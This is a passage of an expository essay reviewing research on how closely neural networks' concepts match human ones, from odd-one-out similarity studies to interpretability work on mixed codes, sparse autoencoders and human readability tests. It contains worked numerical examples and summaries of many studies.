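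## How closely machine concepts already match human ones

Researchers can test the sharing premise on existing machines. If copying the brain is what makes concepts human, networks that resemble the brain more closely than ordinary deep networks should also group things more like people do.

### Picking the odd one out

People find it hard to list everything that goes into their concept of a dog, so psychologists ask them for comparisons instead. In the odd-one-out task, a participant looks at three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for extracting concepts from such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. A suit and a car seem to have little in common on their own, but the flamingo provides a context that makes their similarities easier to see.

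Many of these experiments use THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) analysed about 1.45 million choices by paid online workers. The set of choices has since grown to 4.7 million, still less than half of one per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. The database includes many objects of each kind, so researchers can often predict a choice about one animal from choices about others.

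For a network, researchers can calculate the choice from its internal activity. Each object produces a list of numbers, and one common measure of similarity multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has only three features:

| | Manufactured | Animal | Reddish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flamingo | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 |

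The suit and the car have a similarity of 2 × 1 = 2. The flamingo and the car score 1, because both are reddish, and the suit and the flamingo score 0. The suit and the car are the most similar pair, so the flamingo is the odd one out.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, use a formula that turns the three similarities into probabilities. If S is the similarity of a pair and T sets how random the choices are, then

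P(flamingo is odd) = e^(S(suit, car)/T) / [e^(S(suit, car)/T) + e^(S(flamingo, car)/T) + e^(S(suit, flamingo)/T)].

With T = 1 this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 67%. The suit gets 24% and the car 9%. Doubling every number in the "reddish" column raises the similarity of the flamingo and the car to 4, and the suit becomes the odd one out with a probability of 87%. Two minds with the same features can therefore group things differently if they give those features different weights.

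The simplest score is the percentage of triplets on which the network makes the same choice as a person. Guessing gives 33%. No network can get close to 100%, because people disagree with each other. Avitan and Golan calculate that a participant matches the majority of the others only 67.8% of the time. Researchers also measure how similar each pair of objects is for the network and for people, then correlate the two sets of numbers. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

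### What language models pick up

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the 4.7 million triplets to two commercial models. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. For each model, the researchers then looked for a way to describe every object with a short list of numbers that would reproduce the model's choices. They kept 66 numbers, or dimensions, per object because earlier work had found 66 for people, and they could give most of the dimensions a simple label such as "food-related" or "animal-related".

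Of these dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with some human dimension. This is a fairly lenient standard, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. People also had dimensions for "red", "black" and "tubular" that the models lacked, while the models had separate dimensions for vegetables and for livestock. Du and colleagues suggest that people may include vegetables in a broader food dimension.

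Both models are now several generations old. Du and colleagues couldn't see the commercial models' internal activity, so they also tested two open models. In Qwen2-VL, an image-and-text model, the similarities implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.70 with human similarities, while those calculated from its internal activity correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Most of the study's headline agreement between models and people comes from the models' answers. A model can evidently answer much as people do while its internal activity, at least as measured here, is organized in a less human way.

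Language also conveys some parts of a concept better than others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models agreed closely with people in areas such as emotion, but less well on sensory qualities and how people move when using things. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with additional training on images. A gap remains even when a model can process images. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o made the same odd-one-out choice as people on only 47% of triplets of materials.

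Most people will agree, if pressed, that an orange and a squash are both fruits, but they consider the orange a much better example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested language models on both kinds of judgement, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. To test category membership, they used a program to cluster the words by the numbers each of more than 40 models assigns to them, then compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers.

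Model size was not decisive. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which are little more than tables of words that occur near each other, did about as well as modern models. Much of the coarse structure of human categories must therefore be present in the statistics of ordinary text.

The models did much worse at telling good examples of a category from poor ones. For most models, the correlation with human ratings of how typical an item is was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues calculated these correlations from the numbers a model assigns to a word without any context, which may understate what the model can represent when it reads a sentence. But people also gave their ratings without much context.

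Shani and colleagues think the models compress more aggressively than people do. Their measure is the sum of two quantities, and lower is better. The first is how much information a category name gives about which item someone means. If eight items form two groups of four, the name narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. The second is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category. Language models do better than people on this measure, and Shani and colleagues conclude that people keep details that an efficient compressor would discard. But the comparison may favour the models, because k-means, the clustering program used in the test of categories, forms groups by minimising the same squared distances, whereas human categories developed for other purposes.

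Brain recordings give some idea of what people and language models have in common. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) used scans of seven people listening to stories. They predicted the brain activity first from the internal activity of LLaMA2-7B, then separately from 65 named properties of the words, such as colour, harm and duration. The named properties accounted for 71% of the variance that the language model explained. The overlap was generally greater for concrete properties, such as faces and music, than for abstract ones, such as needs and benefits. But the language model explained only about 4% of the variance in brain activity. The scores for the 65 properties also came from other language models, two of them from the same family.

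### How things look and what they are

Networks trained on photographs are somewhat better evidence than language models of what a machine would learn for itself, although many of these networks learn from labels that people wrote.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They calculated its choices on 20 million triplets and extracted 70 dimensions from them, then used the same method to extract 68 from human choices. The two tables of similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlations declined steadily across the rest.

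The raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classed most of the human ones as semantic, meaning they concern what a thing is or is for. They more often classed the network's dimensions as being about appearance, such as roundness or greenness, or as a mix of the two. Four other networks had the same bias toward appearance, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions.

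Some of the network's dimensions were also less human than they seemed. One appeared to stand for animals, but cages and wire mesh scored highly on it along with some animals, while other animals that people placed firmly in the category scored very low. The researchers had checked the dimensions with standard techniques, including heat maps showing which parts of an image mattered, and found nothing wrong. They discovered the mismatch only when they compared the network with people directly.

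A network's mistakes can show the same bias. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) adds up the probabilities a classifier gives to related answers, so its confidence in "flower" is its total confidence in poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. A classifier that splits its confidence between a rose and a tulip may still have a good concept of a flower, but one that splits it between a rose and something else red probably has a less human concept. Human categories did not explain most of the mistakes the paper examined, because the classifier had learned to separate images by features such as colour. Separately, doctors used the method on a medical dataset and found that some of the dataset's labels differed from the World Health Organization's disease categories, so there is not always a single human scheme to match.

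Du and colleagues found the opposite bias in language models, which lean more on meaning and less on appearance than people do. The most likely explanation is the training data, since text models learn what flamingos are, image models learn what they look like, and people learn both.

Systems that agree on ordinary photographs can also differ greatly in what they ignore. Human eyes cannot distinguish a pure yellow light from a suitable mixture of red and green, and vision scientists call such a pair metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for networks. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. When they used late layers, the network classified the result as it had the original, but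 people and other networks often couldn't recognise it. What each network ignored was therefore partly specific to that network, which counts against the idea that networks are all approaching one way of seeing.

### Whether capable networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks come to represent things more similarly as they grow, even when they differ in design, in training, or in whether they learn from images or text. The suggested reason is that they are all modelling the same world. This is close to Jacob Cannell's argument that good learners approach a single optimum.

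Later tests have narrowed the claim. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) summarise three of these tests in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the platonic representation hypothesis*, found that wide and deep networks can get inflated similarity scores. After correction, the remaining similarity was mainly in which items are close neighbours. For example, if two wide networks represent each of 100 pictures with thousands of random numbers, every picture will be about equally far from every other in both networks, and an uncorrected measure will give them a high similarity score.

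*Understanding the emergence of multimodal representation alignment* (Tjandrasuwita et al., 2025) found that image and text networks seem to align only when the images and text share enough information. *Questioning representational optimism in deep learning* (Kumar, Clune et al., 2025) showed that very different representations can produce similar behaviour. Similar behaviour is weak evidence that networks have similar representations, though neither result refutes convergence.

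Mahner and colleagues' own test covered 162 vision networks. For each network, they calculated the similarities among 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects and broke them down into 50 dimensions. They then matched these dimensions one-to-one with those of every other network and averaged each dimension's match scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same network typically matched each other at only 0.84, so 0.54 is about 64% of the achievable score.

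The more widely shared dimensions were easier for people to understand. Paid raters looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether they had a common theme. They found no common theme for 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Most of the widely shared dimensions represented kinds of things, such as animals or food, sometimes combined with a particular appearance. Networks with more of these dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that helps monkeys recognise objects.

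This is good evidence for the weak form of sharing, in which the machine has a counterpart for each human concept, at least for everyday objects. But it is evidence against the strong form, in which the machine has few other concepts, because the peculiar dimensions contributed as much as the shared ones to each network's overall pattern of similarities. The shared dimensions were not especially human either. When the researchers used only the more shared half of a network's dimensions to predict people's odd-one-out choices, the predictions were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half. Both figures are much closer to guessing than to the two-thirds accuracy with which people predict each other's choices.

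There is also a selection effect, which Mahner and colleagues acknowledge. Their networks were mostly built for tasks that people find useful, and the photographs show objects that people find worth naming. Networks may converge because of these human choices as well as because their data come from the same world.

### What brings a network closer to people

Convolutional networks, unlike transformers, have a basic layout inspired by early studies of the visual cortex, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether brain-like wiring helps a network match human concepts. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel et al., 2022) found that a network's architecture and size had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements. The training data and objective had much larger effects.

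In the 162-network study, architecture also had no statistically significant effect on how widely shared dimensions were among 64 networks trained on the same classification task, 34 of them convolutional and 21 transformers. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice, including training data or objective, explains the shared dimensions, though their figures suggest that these two matter somewhat. Among 25 networks with the same architecture and images, those trained to recognise objects and scenes developed more widely shared dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056 on this measure, while networks with the same design trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. These differences fit Cannell's qualification that the optimum depends on the learner's criteria and data.

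A convolutional network resembles the cortex only loosely and doesn't learn by the cortex's rule. These comparisons show that a similar layout is not enough to make concepts human. But none of them includes an artificial cortex that learned for itself, so they don't show that one would fail to form human concepts.

Better performance does not seem to be enough either. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre argued that vision networks once grew more like primate vision as their accuracy improved, but that this trend has levelled off and in some cases reversed. The most accurate networks may use visual strategies that primates don't. Linsley and colleagues want vision scientists to develop algorithms based on biological vision instead of waiting for AI progress to supply them. This is a reasonable argument for trying brain-like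 designs, but not evidence that they work.

Training networks on more lifelike data has had disappointing results so far. Ecoset is a collection of natural images that its designers chose with human experience in mind. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on it had severe difficulty matching human similarity judgements. Still images capture little of what a child experiences, so this doesn't settle whether richer experience would help.

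The best evidence for copying an aspect of human learning is in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that people's representations are flexible because people must constantly learn new distinctions from a few examples. For instance, a painter may care about an apple's colour, while a hungry person may care that it is a fruit. Learning to learn in this way is called meta-learning.

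To imitate this pressure, they used a sparse autoencoder to break up CLIP's activity into thousands of features, such as "small animals" or "fabric items". For each feature, a second network saw a series of images and had to predict which ones had the feature, using feedback to work out what the feature was. The network learned to reweight the image descriptions it received from an existing vision network. The researchers then froze those weights and tested whether the reweighted descriptions matched people better than the originals did.

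The reweighted networks matched people better than the originals did in nearly every comparison. For all four vision networks the team tried, reweighting improved predictions of people's choices on THINGS and of activity in high-level visual regions of the human brain. In one of two learning experiments, only two of the four networks improved. As a control, the team trained networks on the same features without requiring them to work out each feature afresh. These networks usually matched people less well than the reweighted ones, so the pressure to learn quickly seems to have contributed to the improvement.

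The team used no human judgements in training, but human concepts still entered through CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions and supplied the features for the guessing games. When the team replaced these with features from an earlier layer, such as textures and object parts, the match with human behaviour got worse in nearly every test. The experiment therefore shows that human-like learning helps a network that already has fairly human concepts to learn from, but not that such learning would produce those concepts from scratch. The experiment also did not copy the brain, since the second network was a transformer.

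The most direct method is to train on human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted a vision network until it predicted people's choices on THINGS 61.7% of the time. They used this "teacher" to generate judgements about a much larger set of photographs, and then trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities. To test the results, they collected new human choices on three kinds of triplet:

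| Kind of triplet | Match before training | Match after training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two things from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The trained networks could score above the level of agreement between people because the researchers compared them with the majority's choice, and a network that reliably predicts the majority will beat a typical individual. The improvement was largest for comparisons between broadly different things. Before training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour and texture, and afterwards it placed them near other animals. Most of the networks also became better at recognising a new category from a single example, which suggests that they had learned more than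 how to pass a similarity test.

So far, training networks on human judgements has done more to make their concepts like human ones than making the networks more like brains has. But this training needs human concepts as an input, whereas supporters of brain-like AI expect them to result from the design. Someone has to collect human judgements about every area in which the match is important.

High scores can mislead here too. Avitan and Golan took 20 vision networks and reweighted each one to fit human choices. They then had one network at a time generate artificial "human" answers, fitted all 20 to those answers, and checked whether the network that had produced them fit best. Even with millions of triplets, it did so less than 80% of the time. Chance would be 5%, so the method is useful, but a network that represents things as people do could still score lower than one that doesn't.

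The range of concepts in these experiments is narrow as well. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) found that networks represented food and animals well but did poorly with royal and sports-related objects. A photograph can show a crown's distinctive shape but not what makes it royal. Researchers cannot use a database of photographed objects to test concepts such as debt and betrayal.

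## Why a shared concept can still be unreadable

Odd-one-out experiments measure which things a network treats as alike. Someone inspecting the network's internals must instead find the numbers that carry a concept and name them correctly. A network can group things exactly as people do and still contain no unit that this person would recognise.

### Two machines that agree about everything

Imagine two tiny machines, each with two units, that represent a mouse, an elephant and a house. The plain machine uses one unit for "animal" and the other for "large". The mixed machine stores the sum of those two numbers in one unit and their difference in the other, each divided by √2:

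| | Plain: "animal" | Plain: "large" | Mixed: sum | Mixed: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Elephant | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| House | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

In the plain machine, the distance between the mouse and the house is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. In the mixed machine, their sums are equal and their differences are 1.41 apart, so the distance is again 1.41. The elephant is 1 away from each of the others in both machines. Plotted as points, the three things form the same triangle in both machines, except that the mixed machine's triangle is turned and flipped over.

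The two machines would also make the same odd-one-out choices. For both machines, multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a similarity of 1 for the mouse and the elephant, 1 for the elephant and the house, and 0 for the mouse and the house. With the formula from the odd-one-out experiments and T = 1, each machine picks the mouse 42% of the time, the house 42% and the elephant 16%. A researcher who compared the machines by these choices would give them a perfect score.

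An inspector could easily interpret the plain machine. One unit is on for the mouse and the elephant and off for the house, so she would probably guess that it means "animal". In the mixed machine, the sum unit has the same value for the mouse and the house and twice that value for the elephant, a pattern that no ordinary word describes. The difference unit is worse because she could easily mislabel it. Its value is highest for the mouse, lower for the elephant and lowest for the house, so she might call it "smallness", but a pebble, which is neither large nor an animal, would score 0, the same as the elephant.

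The mixed machine still has the concept "animal". Adding its two units and dividing by √2 gives 1 for the mouse, 1 for the elephant and 0 for the house, and a later stage of the machine can do this calculation. The concept is a feature in the sense of a direction, but that direction doesn't line up with either unit.

Similarity scores are designed to ignore differences in what single units respond to. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a good score should not change when someone rotates a network's activity, since a rotation preserves every distance between examples. It also points out that the order of a network's units is arbitrary, so a score should at least ignore reshuffling. A score that ignores all rotations also ignores reshuffling, but it loses any information about what single units respond to.

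Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, note that the most popular similarity measures all have this limitation. They propose a stricter measure that pairs the units of two networks. For networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation between paired units under the best possible pairing. For the two machines, it pairs "animal" with the difference unit and "large" with the sum unit, and gives 0.68 instead of a perfect 1. High scores on the usual measures are therefore evidence about how a network arranges its concepts, but provide almost no information about how it codes them.

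### How mixed real networks are

The mixed machine would matter little if training always produced plain ones. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this on AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to recognise kinds of places. For each of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, they compared the parts of a picture where the unit was most active with regions that people had labelled, using nearly 1,200 visual concepts. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the two areas overlapped by more than 4% of their combined area, which is a lenient standard.

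Bau and colleagues then rotated the layer's activity at random and counted again. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotated layer was just as useful for recognising places, because the next layer can undo the rotation, as in the mixed machine. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in the number of matched concepts in both rotated networks.

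So two networks can do the same job equally well and differ greatly in how many of their units a person can name. But the network that training produced was the more readable one. In the same layer, human raters accepted earlier researchers' descriptions of 194 of the 256 units. Something in training must make a readable network more likely than the many networks with mixed units that would work as well.

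One candidate is the activation function, an operation that many networks apply to each unit separately. A common version replaces negative numbers with zero. This changes nothing in the plain machine, which has no negative numbers. In the mixed machine, the house's difference reading goes from −0.71 to 0, which halves its distance from the mouse. Mixing can therefore affect such a network in ways that it wouldn't affect one made only of sums. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) supports this explanation. Rotation made the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, another image network, less readable, but it didn't do this in networks without activation functions, which had far fewer readable units to begin with. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate either, and biological constraints of this kind may push brains towards units with single meanings.

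Khosla and Williams also found that single units respond to similar things across networks more than chance would predict, even in the deep layers of artificial networks and in biological ones. This supports the premise that humans could read an AI's concepts, though similarity can be above chance and still be small. Superposition also limits this support, because when a network represents more features than it has units, no rotation can give every feature its own unit.

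### When a name carries over

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) formalizes what the mixed machine lacks. In its model, a person and a machine observe the same world. The person describes it with her own named concepts, and the machine represents it with unnamed variables that it has learned. They can communicate if she can apply her names to the machine's variables without changing what the names mean.

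Marconato and colleagues compare this to giving her a set of knobs, one for each of her concepts, and a display of the machine's variables. She turns the knob for "large", watches what moves on the display, and gives it that name. This works reliably if each variable that she is supposed to read has the form

machine variable = f(one human concept, noise)

and meets two conditions:

- No mixing: as long as that one concept stays fixed, the variable doesn't change, whatever she does to the other knobs.
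- One direction: as she turns the knob up, the variable on average always rises or always falls.

The plain machine meets both. In the mixed machine, turning up "animal" raises both units by 0.71, while turning up "large" raises the sum unit and lowers the difference unit by the same amount. Because each unit responds to both concepts, there is no obvious unit to label "animal" or "large".

The condition about direction rules out another failure, in which a variable's values are out of order. Suppose a machine has a variable that encodes only temperature, but it stores cold as 3, cool as 1, warm as 4 and hot as 2. A person who saw the variable go from 1 to 4 couldn't tell from the numbers that the room had become warmer. Many researchers try to make machines readable by separating the factors in their representations, and Marconato and colleagues use cases like this to show that separation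 isn't enough.

Marconato and colleagues relax the rule against mixing for concepts that belong together. A machine may store an object's position as a distance and an angle, where a person thinks of left-right and up-down, as long as the person can work out how to convert one description into the other. By this standard, the machine that mixes "animal" and "large" might pass, since most people can handle a sum and a difference once someone tells them the formula. That would depend on whether the two concepts belong together, which Marconato and colleagues regard as a question for psychology and user studies. A layer that mixes 256 unrelated concepts would not pass, because nobody could follow the conversion in their head.

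A variable with the right name can also carry extra information. In an example of what Marconato and colleagues call concept leakage, a network learns to report the shape and size of a small figure from pictures in which the figure is always in the centre. When the figure later appears near the corners, another program can use the "shape" and "size" variables to guess its position with better than chance accuracy. An inspector who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that no decision based on these variables could depend on position.

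Names are even less helpful if the machine connects its concepts differently from people. People know that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. A machine might have one variable that tracks temperature and another that tracks colour, but no link between them in its model of how things work. Both names would be accurate, but if an engineer raised the temperature variable by hand to test the machine's predictions, the colour variable would not change. A readable concept has to help people predict what a system will do, so they also need to know how the system's concepts are linked.

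Marconato and colleagues don't require human and machine concepts to match perfectly. People with somewhat different concepts can still talk to each other, and a machine that sorts apples only needs to share the concepts it uses to explain its sorting. Even with a match, a person can misread a good explanation because she is tired or has too much to read. They also insist that readability depends on the reader, since a word like "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but useless in one for her patient.

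### Finding the right directions

Mixing may not be too bad for someone who already knows which concepts to look for. In the mixed machine, she could label the mouse (animal, not large) and the house (large, not an animal). Those two examples would be enough to work out the conversion, assuming she knew that it consisted of weighted sums. A real network is noisier and would need more examples, but the principle is the same.

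The concepts are harder to read if the code is not a simple rotation. Marconato and colleagues consider a machine that keeps all the information in a person's yes-or-no concepts but scrambles it arbitrarily. Matching the machine's code to ℓ concepts might take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, because each combination of answers could have its own unrelated code. With 20 concepts, that is about a million. If each concept had its own variable, the number would grow only in proportion to ℓ, since changing each variable once would be enough. A machine that shares a person's concepts can therefore be easy or very hard to read, depending on its code.

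It's also harder to collect clear, labelled examples of betrayal than labelled pictures of animals, and an inspector can't collect examples of a concept she hasn't thought of. This is why many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which search for directions without labels. The method assumes that the right description of a network's activity has only a few features active at a time.

In the example of the two machines, describing the mouse, the elephant and the house with the features "animal" and "large" takes four active features in total, two for the elephant and one each for the others. Describing them with the mixed machine's own units takes five. The human description is sparser, so a sparse autoencoder could recover it from the mixed machine. But an autoencoder can have more features than the network has units. If it uses three, with one direction for each thing, the total falls to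 three active features. The feature that points in the "animal" direction would then respond to the mouse but not to the elephant. An inspector who saw it respond to mice, hamsters and cats might well name it "animal", even though it doesn't respond to large animals.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that sparse features need not be human concepts. They compared several common ways of grading sparse autoencoders for vision networks, such as how accurately the features reproduce the network's activity and how few are active at once, with a more direct test. In this test, a language model reads captions for patches of five pictures, along with how strongly a feature responds to each patch, and guesses what the feature stands for. A language model then uses that guess to predict the feature's response to patches of other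 pictures, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. They checked this score in a study with human users. The common grades correlated neither with the score nor with one another, so a good grade is no reason to believe that a feature has one meaning that people would recognise.

### Asking people to read networks

The more reliable approach is to show people a network's units or features and test whether they understand them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel did this for 767 units from nine image networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). For each unit, a participant saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new pictures activated it more. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

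Zimmermann and colleagues found that networks with more human-like decisions were no easier for people to read than the others. People got about 80% of the answers right for every network, where guessing would give 50%, and none of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old. There had been reasons to expect improvement. Earlier work had found that networks trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features more like the ones people use. Larger networks also have more units, so they might have less need for superposition.

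The 80% also overstates how well participants understood a unit, because the two new pictures were the ones that activated it most and least out of a large collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme pictures for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply. Participants could evidently recognise the pictures that activated a unit most without understanding how it responded to more ordinary ones. Ordinary inputs matter more for predicting what a machine will do.

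Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later found that the method has a flaw, because participants can get the right answer by elimination. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, and one of the two new pictures shows corn, a participant can choose the other picture without knowing what the unit detects. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

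The original scores are not comparable across networks because the size of the error differs between them. Zimmermann and colleagues had put the ResNet at 83% and the transformer at 80%. Relative to each network's own baseline, the transformer scores higher, at 27 points above compared with 23 for the ResNet. This undermines the ranking of the networks and makes the finding of no difference between them hard to interpret. It matters less for the drop in accuracy on harder choices, which doesn't depend on comparing networks.

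Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged the further limitation that they tested only single units. They would therefore have scored the mixed machine as unreadable, even though its concepts are easy to recover.

### The most direct test so far

Colin and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They studied six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they learned from labeled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which learn from much broader data for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network, then took one picture from each of 559 categories and selected the three features that mattered most to the network's classification of it. This gave them nearly 6,000 features, all of which affected how a network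 classified pictures.

Participants learned about a feature from an artificial image that activated it strongly, nine photographs that did the same, and heat maps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. They then did one of two tasks:

- Pointing: the participant clicked on the place in a new photograph where she expected the feature to be active. The researchers scaled the scores so that 50 was chance and 100 was perfect.
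- Naming: the participant described the feature in a short sentence and rated her confidence from 1 to 5. A separate image-and-text model scored how well the description fitted the parts of the photographs where the feature was active (plausibility, with chance at 0.19). Another program measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were (agreement).

Neither task offers a wrong answer to eliminate. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their checks:

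| | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, standard size | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People did better than chance on every network, so these features are at least partly readable. But all four foundation models scored below the supervised network of the same size on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on pointing and agreement, so someone's confidence that they understand a feature is weak evidence that they do.

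Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the networks that went along with readability. The table gives the correlation of each property with the three scores, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant:

| Property of the network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of its features | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Match with people on coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
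| Match with people on coarse similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match with people on fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Match with people on fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy at classifying images | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at dividing images into regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
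| Accuracy at telling which parts belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Coarse similarity concerns broad differences, and fine similarity those within a category. Levels is the set of triplets that Muttenthaler and colleagues collected to test their retrained networks. NIGHTS is another set of human judgements about images.

The correlation with coarse similarity is the best direct evidence that a network's concepts are easier to read when humans share them. This is consistent with the example of the two machines, where a perfect similarity score went with unreadable units, because Colin and colleagues tested directions instead of units. A sparse autoencoder can find the same directions in a rotated network as in the original, so the plain and mixed machines should get about the same result on the study's tasks. The experiment therefore concerns what happens after someone has searched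 the code for features. At that stage, dividing the world into roughly the categories that people use seems to make a network easier to read, but matching people on finer distinctions doesn't seem to help.

The evidence is thin, though. With six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 0.71 on Levels is therefore inconclusive and doesn't contradict the 0.84 on THINGS. The study also can't rule out that more capable networks are harder to read, since the correlations for dividing images into regions are negative and nearly as strong. The three scores rise and fall together, so the three significant results for THINGS are closer to one finding than to three.

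Colin and colleagues describe the figures as rank correlations, but with six networks and no ties, a rank correlation can take only certain values, such as 0.83 and 0.89. The figures are more likely to be ordinary correlations, which one or two extreme networks can dominate. The two supervised networks could well be the extreme ones. They learned from labels that people had chosen, which could have given them both human categories and readable features without either one causing the other.

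Locality had the strongest correlations. A feature is local if its activity is concentrated in a small part of the picture, such as a turtle's shell, and not spread over the whole scene. Colin and colleagues measured this with a formula that gives 0 when every pixel of the heat map is equally active and 1 when only one pixel is:

locality = (√n − (sum of activities) / √(sum of squared activities)) / (√n − 1),

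where n is the number of pixels. It makes sense that a compact feature is easier to understand, because the viewer knows where to look. DINOv3's training encourages local features, and it scored nearly nine points higher than DINOv2 on pointing, which suggests that designers can do something about readability directly.

The tasks may also favour local features. One involves pointing, and the plausibility score compares descriptions with small crops around the place where the feature is most active. Using whole pictures gave similar results, so the crops can't fully explain the findings. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between a unit's readability and how concentrated its activity was, but they compared single units, while Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole networks. In any case, locality in a picture doesn't help people read concepts such as debt and betrayal.

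The sparse autoencoders also add some uncertainty. They captured between 71% and 90% of the variation in the networks' activity, so people never saw the rest. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each network from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in it. Restricting the analysis to those features hardly changed the pointing scores. But if half of CLIP's features depend on the random start, some of them are probably not concepts the network uses.

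None of the six networks is brain-like in its wiring or its learning rule. DINOv2 and DINOv3 may be the closest comparison, because an artificial cortex would presumably also learn mostly without labels. Both were less readable than the supervised network of the same size, which is a mild reason not to expect a machine that learns without labels to be easy to read. But on pointing, DINOv3 scored 8.6 points above DINOv2 and only 6.4 below the supervised network, so learning without labels can't be the only reason they were less readable.

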